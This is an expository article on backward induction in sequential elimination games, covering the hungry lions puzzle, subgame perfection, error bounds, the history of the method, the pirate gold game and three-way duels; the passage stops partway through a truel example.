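# Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality in sequential elimination games

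## Games played in turn and the puzzle of the lions and the lamb

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In a sequential game the players move one after another, and later players see what earlier ones did. If the game has to stop after a known number of moves, theorists usually solve it by backward induction, working out what the last player would do, then what the player before would do given that, and so on back to the first. The method gives definite answers, but some of them are odd, and they depend on what the players know about one another. The oddness and the dependence on knowledge are both easy to see in a small family of games in which a player can take a prize but may then lose everything to whoever moves next.

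The simplest game in the family is a puzzle in which N hungry lions stand in a line before a sleeping lamb. The lion at the front chooses whether to eat the lamb. If it declines, the game ends and all the lions go home hungry. If it eats, it falls asleep, and the next lion chooses whether to eat it. A lion that eats a sleeping lion also falls asleep, and play continues until a lion declines or no lions are left in line.

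Every lion prefers eating and surviving to going hungry, and prefers going hungry to eating and then being eaten by the lion behind it. The lions care about nothing else. Does the first lion eat the lamb? A single lion does, since no other lion can threaten it. Readers new to the puzzle may want to try N = 3 before going on.

Dufwenberg and Van Essen tell the puzzle in nearly this form in *King of the Hill* (2016), except that their lion magically turns into a sleeping lamb when it eats. They call it an old problem that seems little known. One of them heard it from Jacob Goeree about twenty years earlier, and they cite a print version by Brams and Kilgour, whose *Backward Induction Is Not Robust* (1998) deals with games whose outcome depends on whether the number of rounds is odd or even. The puzzle also appears in the blog post *Lion Bait* (2005), as a mid-term exam question in undergraduate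 game theory, and on the web page *Q2 BT*, which copies a version with a hundred tigers from Zhou's book of interview questions for quantitative finance jobs.

### The game as a tree

A game tree is a drawing of every way a game could go. It starts from one point, the root, and splits wherever a player has a choice. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, build one from the branching points, a rule that fixes whose turn it is at each of them, and a numerical payoff for each player at every end point, which measures how much the player likes that ending.

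At the root of the two-lion tree, lion 1 chooses whether to eat or decline. If it declines, the game ends with both lions hungry. If it eats, the game reaches a second branching point, where lion 2 chooses. If lion 2 declines, lion 1 is fed and safe and lion 2 is hungry. If lion 2 eats, lion 1 is dead, and lion 2 is fed and safe because no lion is behind it in line.

In an experiment with people playing the lions, Dufwenberg and Van Essen set the payoffs at 8 dollars for the best result, 4 for the middle one and 0 for the worst. With lion 1's payoff first, the three end points of the two-lion tree are (4, 4), (8, 4) and (0, 8). Each additional lion adds one choice at the end of the eating branch, so the tree for N lions is a single line of choices with an exit at each one and N + 1 end points in total.

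As long as each lion is sure what the next one will do, only the order of the payoffs matters, so 100, 3 and 1 would work as well as 8, 4 and 0. The sizes matter when a lion is unsure. With 8, 4 and 0, a lion does better on average by eating if it thinks the chance that the next lion will decline is more than one half. If going hungry were worth 7 instead of 4, that chance would have to be more than seven eighths.

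The puzzle is a game of perfect information, which means that every player knows all the earlier moves when choosing. This is automatic when the lions are in a line, because lion 3 has a choice only if lions 1 and 2 have both eaten. Dufwenberg and Van Essen also designed a variant without perfect information, the ring game. In it, all the players who have not yet taken the prize decide at the same time whether to try for it, and a random draw picks one of those who try. Perfect information covers only past moves, not what a lion knows about how the lions behind it think.

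### Rational choice and reasoning from the end

Rationality here means choosing what best serves one's own preferences, given what one knows or believes. Apt and Simon call a player rational if he aims to maximise his own outcome. Arieli and Aumann (2015), in *The logic of backward induction*, are more lenient and call a player irrational only if he takes an action while certain that a different one would give a higher payoff. Suppose a lion thinks it 90 per cent likely that the next lion will eat it, and eats all the same. With payoffs of 8, 4 and 0, it gives up a sure 4 for an average of 0.8. This looks foolish, but it is not irrational by Arieli and Aumann's definition, because the lion was not certain that it would be eaten. The two definitions agree when every lion is certain what the next one will do, as the usual solution of the puzzle assumes.

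None of this requires a player to be selfish. Bonanno (2015), in *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)*, illustrates this with two business partners, Amy and Beth, who are dividing assets worth $100,000. Amy can offer an even split or a 70–30 split in her own favour. Beth can accept, or reject and go to court, where she can expect $40,000 less $20,000 in legal fees. If Beth cares only about money, she will accept either offer, since even the smaller share of $30,000 is more than the $20,000 she would net in court. Amy foresees this and offers 70–30. But if Beth feels strongly enough about fairness to give up $10,000 rather than accept the smaller share, she would reject 70–30, so Amy offers the even split. Beth is rational in both cases and the method of reasoning is the same; only her preferences differ. The lions puzzle therefore has to state the lions' preferences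 explicitly, because a lion that would risk death for a meal would be playing a different game.

Backward induction, as Bonanno describes it, fills in a game tree from the end to the root. At a branching point whose every continuation already has payoffs, the procedure selects the best move for the player who chooses there and assigns that move's payoffs to the point, as if the game ended there. This repeats until the root has payoffs. When two moves are equally good for the player, the procedure can select either, so some games have several solutions. The lions puzzle has only one, because declining brings a lion 4 and eating brings 8 or 0, so no lion is ever indifferent. In the two-lion tree, lion 2 gets 8 by eating and 4 by declining, so it eats, and the second branching point takes the payoffs (0, 8). Lion 1 then gets 0 by eating and 4 by declining, so it declines and the lamb lives.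 For longer lines of N lions, the same steps show that the lamb dies when N is odd and lives when N is even.

### Plans and paths

Lion 2 never moves in that solution, but lion 1 declines to eat because of what lion 2 would have done. Game theorists therefore distinguish a plan, which they usually call a "strategy", from a path. A plan lists what a player would do at every point where that player might have to move. The path is the sequence of moves actually made, and any point that play does not reach is off the path. Each lion has at most one turn, so its plan is a single instruction to eat or to decline if that turn comes. Ten lions with two possible plans each can combine them in 1,024 ways, but these produce only eleven different paths, because no later lion gets a turn once one declines.

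Bonanno gives some reasons to plan even for a turn that one's own earlier move has ruled out. A player might slip while carrying out a plan, or might be writing instructions for an agent who could slip. On another reading, a plan is what the other players believe this player would do. That reading suits the lions best, because lion 1 only needs a correct belief about lion 2's intentions.

The Incidental Economist's *Hierarchy of Hungry Cannibals* is a related puzzle in which ten cannibals, ranked from 1 to 10, find a shipwrecked sailor. Each cannibal who eats falls asleep, and the one ranked just below may then eat the sleeper. Unlike in the lions' game, if cannibal 1 declines the sailor, the offer passes to cannibal 2, then to 3, and so on. The Incidental Economist's *Analysis of the “Hierarchy of Hungry Cannibals” Game* finds that only the even-numbered cannibals would eat if given the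 choice. When the game is played, cannibal 1 passes, cannibal 2 eats the sailor, and cannibal 3 leaves cannibal 2 alone. Nobody else gets a turn, so the other four cannibals who would eat never do.

Ten lions in a line have the same plans as the ten cannibals, but the game plays out differently because lion 1's refusal ends it and the lamb goes free. A solver who overlooks this stopping rule can otherwise reason correctly and still be wrong about whether the prey survives.

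### What makes a game an elimination game

The lions and the cannibals are both playing elimination games, in which players act in sequence and one player's move can remove another from play or make that player lose the prize. Dufwenberg and Van Essen call their own versions "capture" games. An elimination game has a fixed end, where backward induction can start. Taking the prize exposes the taker to the next player, so the value of a move depends on someone else's later choice. Each player usually moves only once.

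That last feature removes a difficulty that troubles many other sequential games. Consider the chain-store game of the economist Reinhard Selten, which Bonanno describes. A chain has a shop in each of two towns and faces one possible competitor in each, first in town 1 and then in town 2. It earns $5 million in a town if no competitor enters. If one does, the chain can share the market and earn $2 million there, or start a price war and earn nothing. Fighting in town 1 would make sense if it frightened off the competitor in town 2, since the chain would then earn $5 million in total instead of $4 million. But backward induction implies that the second competitor will enter whatever happened in town 1, because it can see that the chain will have nobody left to frighten and will share the market. Fighting first would then bring a total of only $2 million. Many people still find the threat believable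 because the chain will move again, so its conduct in one town seems to be evidence about its conduct in the next. By contrast, a lion that has eaten is asleep, so nobody has to guess what it will do next. Arieli and Aumann call games of perfect information in which each player moves just once "simple".

The structure also appears outside puzzles. Dufwenberg and Van Essen suggest treating a warlord or dictator as the lamb and ministers or foot-soldiers as the lions. A minister who topples the ruler takes his place and becomes the next target. They see a likely parallel in societies with weak property rights, where whoever takes another's goods may lose them to a third person. These are analogies, and real ministers do not act in a fixed order or all rank the outcomes the same way. The Incidental Economist offers the cannibals as a model of nuclear proliferation but calls it far too simple.

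### Two open questions

The backward solution depends on what each lion believes about the others. With two lions, lion 1 needs to know only that lion 2 prefers a safe meal to hunger and will act on that preference. In a longer line, lion 1 must also have a view of what lion 2 expects from lion 3, and of what lion 2 thinks lion 3 expects. Popular versions of the puzzle differ in how much of this they write into the rules. The Conversation's *Lions and lambs* (2017) assumes common knowledge of rationality, meaning that the lions are rational, know that the others are, know that the others know, and so on without end. In The Incidental Economist's version, the cannibals know that the others are rational, and common knowledge is an optional further assumption. *Door Number…?* (2015), in the student magazine XRDS, describes its hundred lions as "infinitely logical" and aware of their surroundings,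 and allows no further assumptions. All three use the same backward argument, so unless the stronger assumptions are unnecessary, some versions probably leave out premises it needs. Dufwenberg and Van Essen report that backward induction is controversial among scholars of the subject because justifying it generally takes strong and questionable assumptions.

The other question is why able reasoners disagree about the answer. Dufwenberg and Van Essen found that even colleagues who knew game theory stumbled over the puzzle. They conjecture that when N is large, many people do not realise that they can work backwards. Some disagreement may instead come from the wording. According to the publisher's page for Bellos's *Perilous Problems for Puzzle Lovers*, another lion "will" eat any lion that falls asleep. Taken literally, this means that eating the sheep is fatal for a lion whenever other lions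 are present, so the sheep survives among nine lions as well as among ten. Under the usual rules, ten lions spare it and nine do not. Some solvers also follow the backward argument but doubt that hungry lions would. They may give the same answer as someone who never saw the argument, so the answer alone does not show whether a solver understood it.

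## Solving the puzzle from the last lion back

The last lion in the line is the only one that can choose without forecasting anyone else's choice, so the solution starts there. Apt and Simon set out the method as a short algorithm for any finite game of perfect information:

1. Find a branching point where every available move ends the game.
2. Among those moves, pick one that gives the highest payoff to the player whose turn it is.
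3. Record that move as the player's plan for that point.
4. Delete the moves and give the point itself the payoffs of the recorded move, so that it becomes an end point.
5. If any branching point remains, go back to step 1. Otherwise stop. The recorded moves are the solution.

In a tree with many branches, several points may qualify at step 1, and taking them in any order gives the same result. The lions' tree is a single line, so only one point qualifies in each round, and solving the puzzle for N lions takes N rounds.

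As before, a single lion eats and the first of two declines. With three lions, lion 3 would eat, so lion 2 would decline, since it would get 0 by eating and 4 by declining. Lion 1 can therefore eat the lamb safely, and it does. The table shows the four rounds for four lions.

| Lion to move | Its payoff from declining | Its payoff from eating | Choice | Payoffs passed back, lions 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
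| 4 | 4 | 8 | eats | 0, 0, 0, 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | declines | 0, 8, 4, 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | eats | 0, 8, 4, 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | declines | 4, 4, 4, 4 |

The rows for lions 4, 3 and 2 repeat the three-lion solution, with lion 1 in place of the lamb. Every longer line contains the shorter ones in this way, and the general proof relies on this fact.

### Why the answer turns on odd and even

A lion with n lions left in line, counting itself, eats exactly when n is odd. The proof uses mathematical induction, which shows that a statement holds for 1 and that, if it holds for any number, it holds for the next.

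For n = 1, the lion eats because no lion is behind it. Now suppose the claim holds for some n, and consider a lion with n + 1 left. If it eats, the next lion will have n left. When n is odd, the next lion would eat, so our lion would get 0 by eating and 4 by declining. It therefore declines, as the claim requires for even n + 1. When n is even, the next lion would decline, so our lion would get 8 by eating and 4 by declining. It therefore eats, as the claim requires for odd n + 1. The claim holds for n + 1, and so by induction for every n.

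If every lion follows the solution, the first lion in an even line declines and the game ends. In an odd line of three or more, the first lion eats, the second declines, and the rest never get a turn. No lion dies in either case. The odd-even effect is that adding one lion at the back reverses the first lion's choice, even though the added lion never gets a turn.

A cycle of two arises because each lion's best choice depends only on what the next one would do. Other games have longer cycles. Kamiński (2017), in *Backward Induction*, describes a race in which two players take turns naming a number, each at most ten higher than the last, and the first to reach 100 wins. A player who says 89 can always win, because the opponent must then say a number from 90 to 99. Similarly, a player who says 78 can always reach 89, and the same reasoning continues down in steps of eleven to 1, so the first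 player can win by opening with 1.

### Nash equilibrium and threats nobody would carry out

A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, in which nobody can gain by changing their own plan while the others keep theirs. The backward solution always has this property. With three lions, there are also other Nash equilibria, and the lamb survives in some of them.

Suppose lion 1 plans to decline, while lions 2 and 3 each plan to eat if their turn comes. The game ends at once and every lion gets 4. Lion 1 cannot gain by eating, because lion 2 would then eat it. Lions 2 and 3 cannot gain by changing their plans, because their turns never come. So this is a Nash equilibrium, even though backward induction has lion 1 eating when the number of lions is odd.

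Lion 1 holds back because it believes lion 2 would eat it. But if lion 1 did eat, lion 2 would have to choose between going home hungry and eating a meal that leads to its own death, since lion 3 would eat next. It would go home. Lion 2's plan to eat lion 1 is safe for lion 2 only as long as nobody tests the threat. Kamiński traces the idea of such an "incredible threat" to the economist Thomas Schelling and illustrates it with the Cold War. If the United States threatens a nuclear response to a Soviet conventional attack on Western Europe, and the Soviets believe it, they don't attack, and neither side can gain by changing its plan alone. But once an attack has happened, the United States in this game prefers a conventional defence.

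Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules such plans out. A subgame is the rest of the game from some branching point onwards, treated as a separate game. A set of plans is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, so no player can gain by deviating at any point, whether or not play reaches it. The plans above fail in the subgame that starts with lion 2, because lion 2 would get 4 instead of 0 by switching to decline.

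Three lions with two possible plans each have eight combinations, three of which are Nash equilibria: eat, decline, eat (the backward solution); decline, eat, eat; and decline, eat, decline. In the last of these, lion 3 would turn down a safe meal. That refusal threatens nobody, but it makes it sensible for lion 2 to eat, which in turn keeps lion 1 away from the lamb. Kamiński points out, with an example of his own, that the informal idea of an incredible threat gives no grounds for rejecting plans that are absurd but not threatening. Subgame perfection does rule out such plans, in this case because lion 3 would gain 4 by eating if its turn came.

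Apt and Simon prove that in finite games of perfect information, each way of running backward induction gives a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and together they give all of them.

The algorithm checks only one move at a time, but MIT OpenCourseWare's *Backward Induction* shows that in a finite game, a player with several turns cannot gain by changing several moves together either. Any rival plan can be turned into the algorithm's plan by replacing its moves one at a time, starting from the player's last turn. No replacement lowers the player's payoff, and a finite game needs only finitely many, so the rival plan cannot have been better. The argument can fail in an infinite game. Suppose a player chooses "good" or "bad" every day forever and gets 1 only by choosing "good" every time. Always choosing "bad" passes the one-move check, since changing a single day gains nothing, but always choosing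 "good" is better. Each lion has at most one turn, so checking one move at a time is enough for the lion puzzle.

Another test also works because each lion has only one turn. Suppose every lion has a tiny chance of slipping and doing the opposite of what it planned. Lion 1 may then eat by accident and give lion 2 a turn, so planning to eat now lowers lion 2's expected payoff. Selten based a solution called perfect equilibrium on such slips. Asheim (2022) explains in *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox* that applying perfect equilibrium to whole plans always yields the backward solution when each player moves only once, but not necessarily when a player moves more than once.

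### How much error the solution tolerates

So far each lion has been certain what the next one would do. Dufwenberg and Van Essen relax this assumption by supposing that each other player follows the backward solution with probability p and otherwise does the opposite. They work out how low p can go before a rational player should abandon the solution.

For lions in a line the calculation is short, because a lion's payoff depends only on its own choice and the next lion's. With payoffs of 8, 4 and 0, as noted earlier, eating pays on average only if the next lion is more likely than not to decline. Behind a lion with an even number left, the next lion declines only by mistake, with probability 1 − p, so declining is best if p is at least 1/2. Behind a lion with an odd number left, the next lion, if there is one, declines with probability p, so eating is best under the same condition. The last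 lion should eat whatever p is. The solution therefore stays best for every p of at least 1/2, however long the line. (Their ring game, where several players can strike in the same round, is less forgiving and needs p of about 0.77 with three players and 0.86 with five.)

The figure of 1/2 comes from the payoffs. To see how, let eating safely be worth 1, dying be worth 0, and going hungry be worth r, a number between them. Any payoffs in the right order fit this scale: subtract the payoff for dying from the other two, then divide the hungry payoff by the safe one. A lion that is supposed to eat now gets p on average by eating and r by declining, so it needs p ≥ r. A lion that is supposed to decline gets r by declining and 1 − p on average by eating, so it needs p ≥ 1 − r. A line of three or more lions contains both sorts, and the whole solution is best only if

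p ≥ max(r, 1 − r).

With payoffs of 8, 4 and 0, r is 1/2, the most forgiving value possible. Payoffs of 100, 3 and 1 make r equal to 2/99 and raise the bound to about 0.98. Hunger is then almost as bad as death, so a lion that ought to decline would eat if it saw even a 3 per cent chance of a lion behind it making a mistake.

When a life is at stake, r is more likely to be close to 1. A lion with r = 0.95 is indifferent between going hungry and a gamble with a 95 per cent chance of a safe meal and a 5 per cent chance of death, which most people would still consider reckless. The bound is now 0.95, but only a lion that is supposed to eat needs p to be that high, because it must be 95 per cent sure that the next one will hold back. A lion that is supposed to decline needs only p ≥ 0.05, so it can have very little confidence in the others and still be right to decline. At p = 0.9, the first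 of three lions gets 0.9 on average by eating and 0.95 by going home, so it should leave the lamb alone. The first of four should also leave it alone.

Errors have an even larger effect if the lions account for them at every step of the backward induction. Suppose everyone knows that each lion does the opposite of what it intends one time in ten. With r = 0.95, no lion with another behind it will choose to eat, because the next lion's chance of declining is at most 0.9. Apart from slips, the lamb then survives in every line of two or more lions, and the odd-even pattern disappears. With payoffs of 100, 3 and 1, the same error rate makes every lion choose to eat, because the next lion always has at least a one-in-ten chance of declining and a lion with those payoffs needs only about a one-in-fifty chance. The odd-even pattern is therefore fairly fragile unless the payoff for going hungry is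 near the middle of the scale or the lions very rarely err.

### When there is more than one solution

A game can have more than one solution only if ties occur at step 2 of the algorithm. Apt and Simon rule out such ties by requiring that the player who moves at each branching point have a different payoff at every end point that could still follow. The game with three or more lions does not meet this condition, because lion 1 gets 0 once lion 2 has eaten it, whether or not lion 3 then eats lion 2. The solution is still unique, because lion 1 never has to choose between those two endings.

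Ties cause trouble when a player has to choose between the tied moves. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, gives the example of a challenger deciding whether to enter a market where an established firm could either fight or give way. The challenger gets 2 if it enters and the established firm gives way, 1 if it stays out, and 0 if it enters and the established firm fights. If fighting is worse for the established firm than giving way, the challenger can expect it to give way, and so enters. If the two are equally good for the established firm, the challenger cannot use backward induction to predict the response, and so cannot use it to decide whether to enter.

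The same difficulty arises if the lions are starving, so that a lion that goes without food dies as surely as one that is eaten. The payoffs become 8, 0 and 0. With three lions, lion 3 still eats, but lion 2 gets 0 either way. If lion 2 declines, lion 1 should eat. If lion 2 eats, lion 1 is also indifferent, which gives two more solutions. One of the three is (decline, eat, eat), which relied on a non-credible threat when a hungry lion could survive. The threat is now credible because lion 2 has nothing to lose by carrying it out, so the lamb may or may not be eaten. The error bound is consistent with this. At r = 0 it requires p = 1, because any chance of a mistake is then a good reason to eat.

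Apt and Simon show that even with ties, all subgame-perfect equilibria give the same payoffs if every change of plan that leaves a player's own payoff the same also leaves everyone else's the same. The starving lions game does not meet this condition, because lion 2 is indifferent but its choice decides whether lion 1 lives.

If the line of lions is endless, backward induction has no last lion to start from. Each lion should still eat exactly when the next one would decline, so the choices must alternate, but the odd-even argument cannot determine whether lion 1 eats or declines. Both patterns are subgame-perfect. *Generalized Backward Induction* sets out a broader procedure that also covers games without an end, and proves that its solutions coincide with the subgame-perfect equilibria when players do not randomise. This broader procedure therefore cannot choose between the two patterns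 either.

### Where the method came from

Textbooks often credit backward induction to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper on chess. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated the paper into English and concluded that it does not use the method. Zermelo wanted to define a winning position mathematically and to find how many moves a player in such a position needs to force a win. He allowed games to go on forever, so there was not always a last move to reason back from. He argued instead that a forced win never takes more moves than there are positions in the game. If it did, some position would occur twice, and the winner could win sooner by playing the first time as they did the second.

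Even this argument was incomplete. The Hungarian mathematician Dénes Kőnig noticed that if White made the later move the first time, Black might reply differently, so White might not get the same win. Zermelo sent Kőnig a corrected proof, which Kőnig included in his 1927 paper.

According to the result now known as Zermelo's theorem, either White can force a win in chess, Black can, or both can force at least a draw. Scholars disagree about how much credit Zermelo deserves for it. Schwalbe and Walker regard it as a minor part of his paper, which is mainly about how many moves a win takes, and find a clear general statement in work that László Kalmár published in 1928–29. Larson (2008), in *Introduction to Zermerlo's 1913 and 1927b*, agrees that the theorem was not Zermelo's main concern and finds his argument for it incomplete, but still considers it the paper's most significant contribution.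 Neither account gives much support to the textbook story that Zermelo solved chess-like games by working back from the end.

According to Schwalbe and Walker, the first proof by backward induction seems to be in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Kamiński says the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg had used the reasoning implicitly in 1934, in a model where one firm moves before another. Kamiński finds von Neumann's version very complicated and credits Harold Kuhn with clarifying it in 1953. In *Games of Perfect Information*, Etessami gives a modern statement of Kuhn's theorem, which says that every finite game of perfect information, with any number of players, has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which no player randomises. Kuhn's paper may also have started the confusion about Zermelo. Schwalbe and Walker found no earlier work that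 linked Zermelo to induction, and Larson found that only Kőnig and Kalmár had cited Zermelo's 1913 paper before Kuhn.

Selten introduced subgame perfection in 1965 but called it simply "perfect". In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), he decided that the name had been premature and kept "perfect" for a stricter solution based on players making small mistakes. The older concept has been called "subgame perfect" ever since.

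## Pirates, three-way duels and other elimination games

The lions can only eat or decline, but players in other elimination games can pay rivals to spare them or choose which rival to attack. Backward induction still solves many of these games, though small changes in the rules can change who survives. If nobody knows which round will be the last, backward induction may have no starting point.

### Dividing the pirates' gold

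In the pirate game, a crew has to share out 100 indivisible gold coins. The fiercest pirate proposes a division and everyone, including him, votes on it. If at least half vote in favour, the crew adopts it and the game ends. Otherwise they throw the proposer overboard and the next fiercest pirate makes a proposal. In *A Puzzle for Pirates*, Stewart (1999) starts with ten pirates, using a version he says had been circulating for at least ten years.

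Each pirate wants above all to stay alive, and then to get as much gold as possible. If a vote makes no difference to his life or his gold, he prefers to see the proposer thrown overboard. The numbering starts with the meekest pirate, so pirate 1 would be the last to propose.

With two pirates left, pirate 2 proposes to keep everything, and his own vote is enough to pass the proposal. With three left, pirate 3 needs one more vote. Pirate 1 would get nothing if the game went down to two, so pirate 3 wins him over with one coin and keeps 99. Pirate 4 also needs one more vote, and pirate 2's is the cheapest because he would get nothing from pirate 3. Pirate 5 needs two more votes, and he buys them from pirates 1 and 3, who would get nothing from pirate 4.

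| Pirates left | Votes needed | Pirate 5 | Pirate 4 | Pirate 3 | Pirate 2 | Pirate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | – | – | – | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | – | – | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | – | 99 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 98 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

So the fiercest of five keeps 98 coins, and the division from fiercest to meekest is (98, 0, 1, 0, 1). By the same reasoning, the fiercest of ten keeps 96 and gives one coin each to pirates 8, 6, 4 and 2.

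The tie rule matters most when two pirates are left. Suppose a proposal needed more than half the votes. Pirate 2 would then need pirate 1's support and could not get it even by offering all 100 coins, because pirate 1 could throw him overboard and take them anyway. To avoid that, pirate 2 would vote for anything pirate 3 proposed, and pirate 3 would keep everything. Pirate 4 would need two votes besides his own and would pay pirates 1 and 2 one coin each for theirs. Pirate 5 would also need two more votes. He could get pirate 3's for one coin, but he would have to pay pirate 1 or pirate 2 two coins, since each could expect one from pirate 4. He would keep 97 coins, and there would be two solutions, depending on whether he paid pirate 1 or pirate 2.

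The price of a vote depends on the pirates' preference for throwing the proposer overboard when their own gold is the same either way. If they preferred to spare him, pirate 1 would vote for pirate 3 without a bribe. Fiercer proposers would not need bribes either, so the fiercest pirate would keep all 100 coins however large the crew. The preference also determines who gets the bribes. Pirate 4 cannot buy pirate 1's vote with one coin, because pirate 1 can throw him overboard and still get a coin from pirate 3.

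If the rules did not settle how an indifferent pirate votes, the game would have several solutions. Megiddo (2023), in *On “Indifference” and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information*, argues that theorists cannot resolve such ties by assuming tiny changes in payoffs, because an indifferent player's choice may greatly affect others, whose responses may then greatly affect that player. Megiddo suggests refining the idea of rationality so that players break ties based on other players' payoffs, for example by playing tit-for-tat.

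The solution also assumes that each pirate votes as if his vote could decide the matter. If the pirates vote simultaneously, there are other equilibria. Suppose the other four plan to reject whatever pirate 5 proposes. If one of them switched, pirate 5 would have only two of the three votes he needs, so nobody gains by switching. This cannot happen if the pirates vote one at a time and hear each vote, because those who want the proposal to pass can tell when their votes are needed.

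### When the gold runs out

Stephen Omohundro, who sent Stewart the puzzle, asked what happens with 500 pirates and the same 100 coins. Up to pirate 200, each proposer can buy the votes he needs and keep at least one coin. Pirate 201 needs 101 votes, and survives by giving one coin to each odd-numbered pirate from 1 to 199 and keeping none. Pirate 202 also needs 101 votes and also survives with nothing, by giving one coin each to any 100 of the 101 pirates who would get nothing under pirate 201's proposal.

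Pirate 203 needs 102 votes but can buy only 100 and cast one, so he dies if he has to make a proposal. He will therefore vote for any proposal by pirate 204, because his own turn comes next if it fails. Pirate 204 also needs 102 votes, and he gets them from pirate 203, himself and the 100 pirates he bribes.

Pirate 205 cannot count on free votes from pirates 203 and 204, who are safe once pirate 204 is the proposer and would enjoy seeing pirate 205 drown. He dies if he proposes, as do pirates 206 and 207. Pirate 208 gets the 104 votes he needs because pirates 205, 206 and 207 vote for him to save their own lives.

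Counting votes shows which pirates above number 200 can save themselves. Suppose pirate 200 + m can, and consider the pirate j places above him, with no safe proposer in between. He can buy 100 votes and cast his own, and the j − 1 pirates in between support him for free, which gives him 100 + j votes. He needs half of 200 + m + j, which is 100 + (m + j)/2, so he has enough once j reaches m. The next safe proposer after pirate 200 + m is therefore pirate 200 + 2m. Starting from pirate 201, the safe numbers are 201, 202, 204, 208, 216, 232, 264, 328, 456 and so on, each 200 plus a power of two. In a crew of 500, the 44 fiercest go overboard one after another, and then pirate 456 survives but gets no gold. If there is no gold to divide, the safe numbers are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

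Dufwenberg and Van Essen mention that the pirate game is related to the lion game, and note that its results depend starkly on the number of players but show no odd-even effect. This is true of whether the proposer survives, since the gaps between safe numbers keep doubling. In small crews, though, the division of coins does alternate, with pirate 1 getting one coin in a crew of three, five or seven and none in a crew of two, four or six.

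### Three-way duels

A truel is a duel among three people. Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* traces the problem to Kinnaird in 1946 and notes that by custom the contestants fire at each other's balloons. Unlike a lion, a player in a truel can choose whom to attack, and an attack may fail.

In *Quantum two and three person duels*, Flitney and Abbott first work through an ordinary truel in which Alice hits one time in three, Bob hits two times in three, and Charles never misses. They fire in that order, repeatedly, until one is left. Each wants to be the sole survivor, ammunition is unlimited, and anyone may fire into the air. What should Alice do with her first shot?

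The solution to the three-way duel starts with two survivors and works up to three, because the number of survivors can only go down. It can't start from a last round, because two poor shooters could keep missing for any number of rounds.

Let W be Alice's chance of winning a duel against Bob when she fires first. She wins at once with probability 1/3. With probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 both miss, and they are back where they began. So

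W = 1/3 + (2/9)W,

which gives W = 3/7. If Bob fires first, she wins only if he misses, so her chance is 1/3 × 3/7 = 1/7. Against Charles, she wins with probability 1/3 if she fires first and has no chance if he does. Flitney and Abbott get the same kind of formula by giving each duellist m bullets and letting m grow without limit.

With all three alive, Charles would shoot Bob, because he would rather face Alice's next shot than Bob's. Bob therefore has to hit Charles before Charles fires, and shooting at anyone else is fatal to him. Neither of them aims at Alice while the other is alive. Her chances of being the sole survivor are then:

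- **Firing into the air:** Bob hits Charles with probability 2/3, which leaves Alice with the first shot against Bob. Otherwise Charles kills Bob, which leaves her with the first shot against Charles. Her chance is 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, or about 40 per cent.
- **Aiming at Charles:** If she hits, Bob has the first shot against her. If she misses, she is as well off as if she had fired into the air. Her chance is 1/3 × 1/7 + 2/3 × 25/63 = 59/189, or about 31 per cent.
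- **Aiming at Bob:** If she hits, Charles kills her. Her chance is 2/3 × 25/63 = 50/189, or about 26 per cent.

Alice should fire into the air, since hitting either opponent would leave her worse off than missing. Bob's chance of winning is then 24/63 and Charles's is 14/63, so Alice has the best chance despite being the worst shot, and Charles has the lowest despite never missing. If the rules required everyone to aim at somebody, she would aim at Charles and her chance would fall to 59/189. Bob would gain most from that rule, as his chance would rise to 102/189, or 54 per cent.

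Alice's advantage does not depend only on going first. Amengual and Toral study a version in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* in which a random draw decides who fires next. With hit rates of 100, 80 and 50 per cent, the players survive with probabilities of about 29, 35 and 36 per cent, the reverse of their order of skill. This happens because each player aims at the stronger of their two rivals, so both of the others aim at the best shot and no one aims at the worst. If the players picked their targets at random, their chances of winning would be proportional to their skill.

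Firing into the air is not always right for the weakest player either. *Distribution of winners in truel games* gives an exact condition for when it is, with the weakest player firing first and the best last. If the best shot never misses, the condition simplifies to

b > (1 − b)²(1 − c),

where b is the middle player's hit rate and c the weakest player's. With hit rates of 2/3 and 1/3 the condition holds easily. With 0.3 and 0.2 it fails, because 0.3 is less than 0.392. Bob is then unlikely to remove Charles and is not very dangerous if Alice has to face him afterwards, so she does slightly better by shooting at Charles, with a chance of 28.5 per cent instead of 27.6.

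Working up from fewer survivors also helps with larger groups, where the method looks for plans that depend only on who is alive and whose turn it is. *Static Nuel Games with Terminal Payoff* (2024) proves that an equilibrium in such plans exists for any number of players if nobody may fire into the air. For three players, according to *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel*, earlier results suggest that when there is a fight, the two strongest shoot at each other, and the weakest has the best odds unless the players' skills differ dramatically.

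### Perfect shots and the parity problem

If nobody ever misses, a truel is much closer to the lions' game, because whoever kills one opponent becomes the target of the other. Macmillan Learning's *Theory of Moves* gives each player one bullet and assumes that each wants first to survive and then to have as few others survive as possible. If all three must choose at the same moment, they all fire, since holding fire doesn't protect them. Each then survives with probability 1/4 if the targets are random. If they act in turn, the first player sees that anyone who kills one opponent will be killed by the other, and so holds fire. The others reason the same way, so all three live.

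This peace depends on whether a player who declines to shoot can still shoot later. In the textbook's version, that player keeps the bullet and can use it against anyone who fires. Suppose instead that each player gets just one turn, and a player who passes loses the chance to shoot. The last player can then shoot without fear, so the middle player has a reason to shoot before that happens. Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000) find in *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels* that somebody always dies in this one-round version.

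They also let the game run for a known number of rounds, with unlimited bullets. Each player wants first to survive, then to have as few surviving opponents as possible, and finally, if only one opponent dies, for it to be the one they dislike more. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charles fire in that order and are now all perfect shots. Alice most dislikes Bob, Bob most dislikes Charles, and Charles most dislikes Alice.

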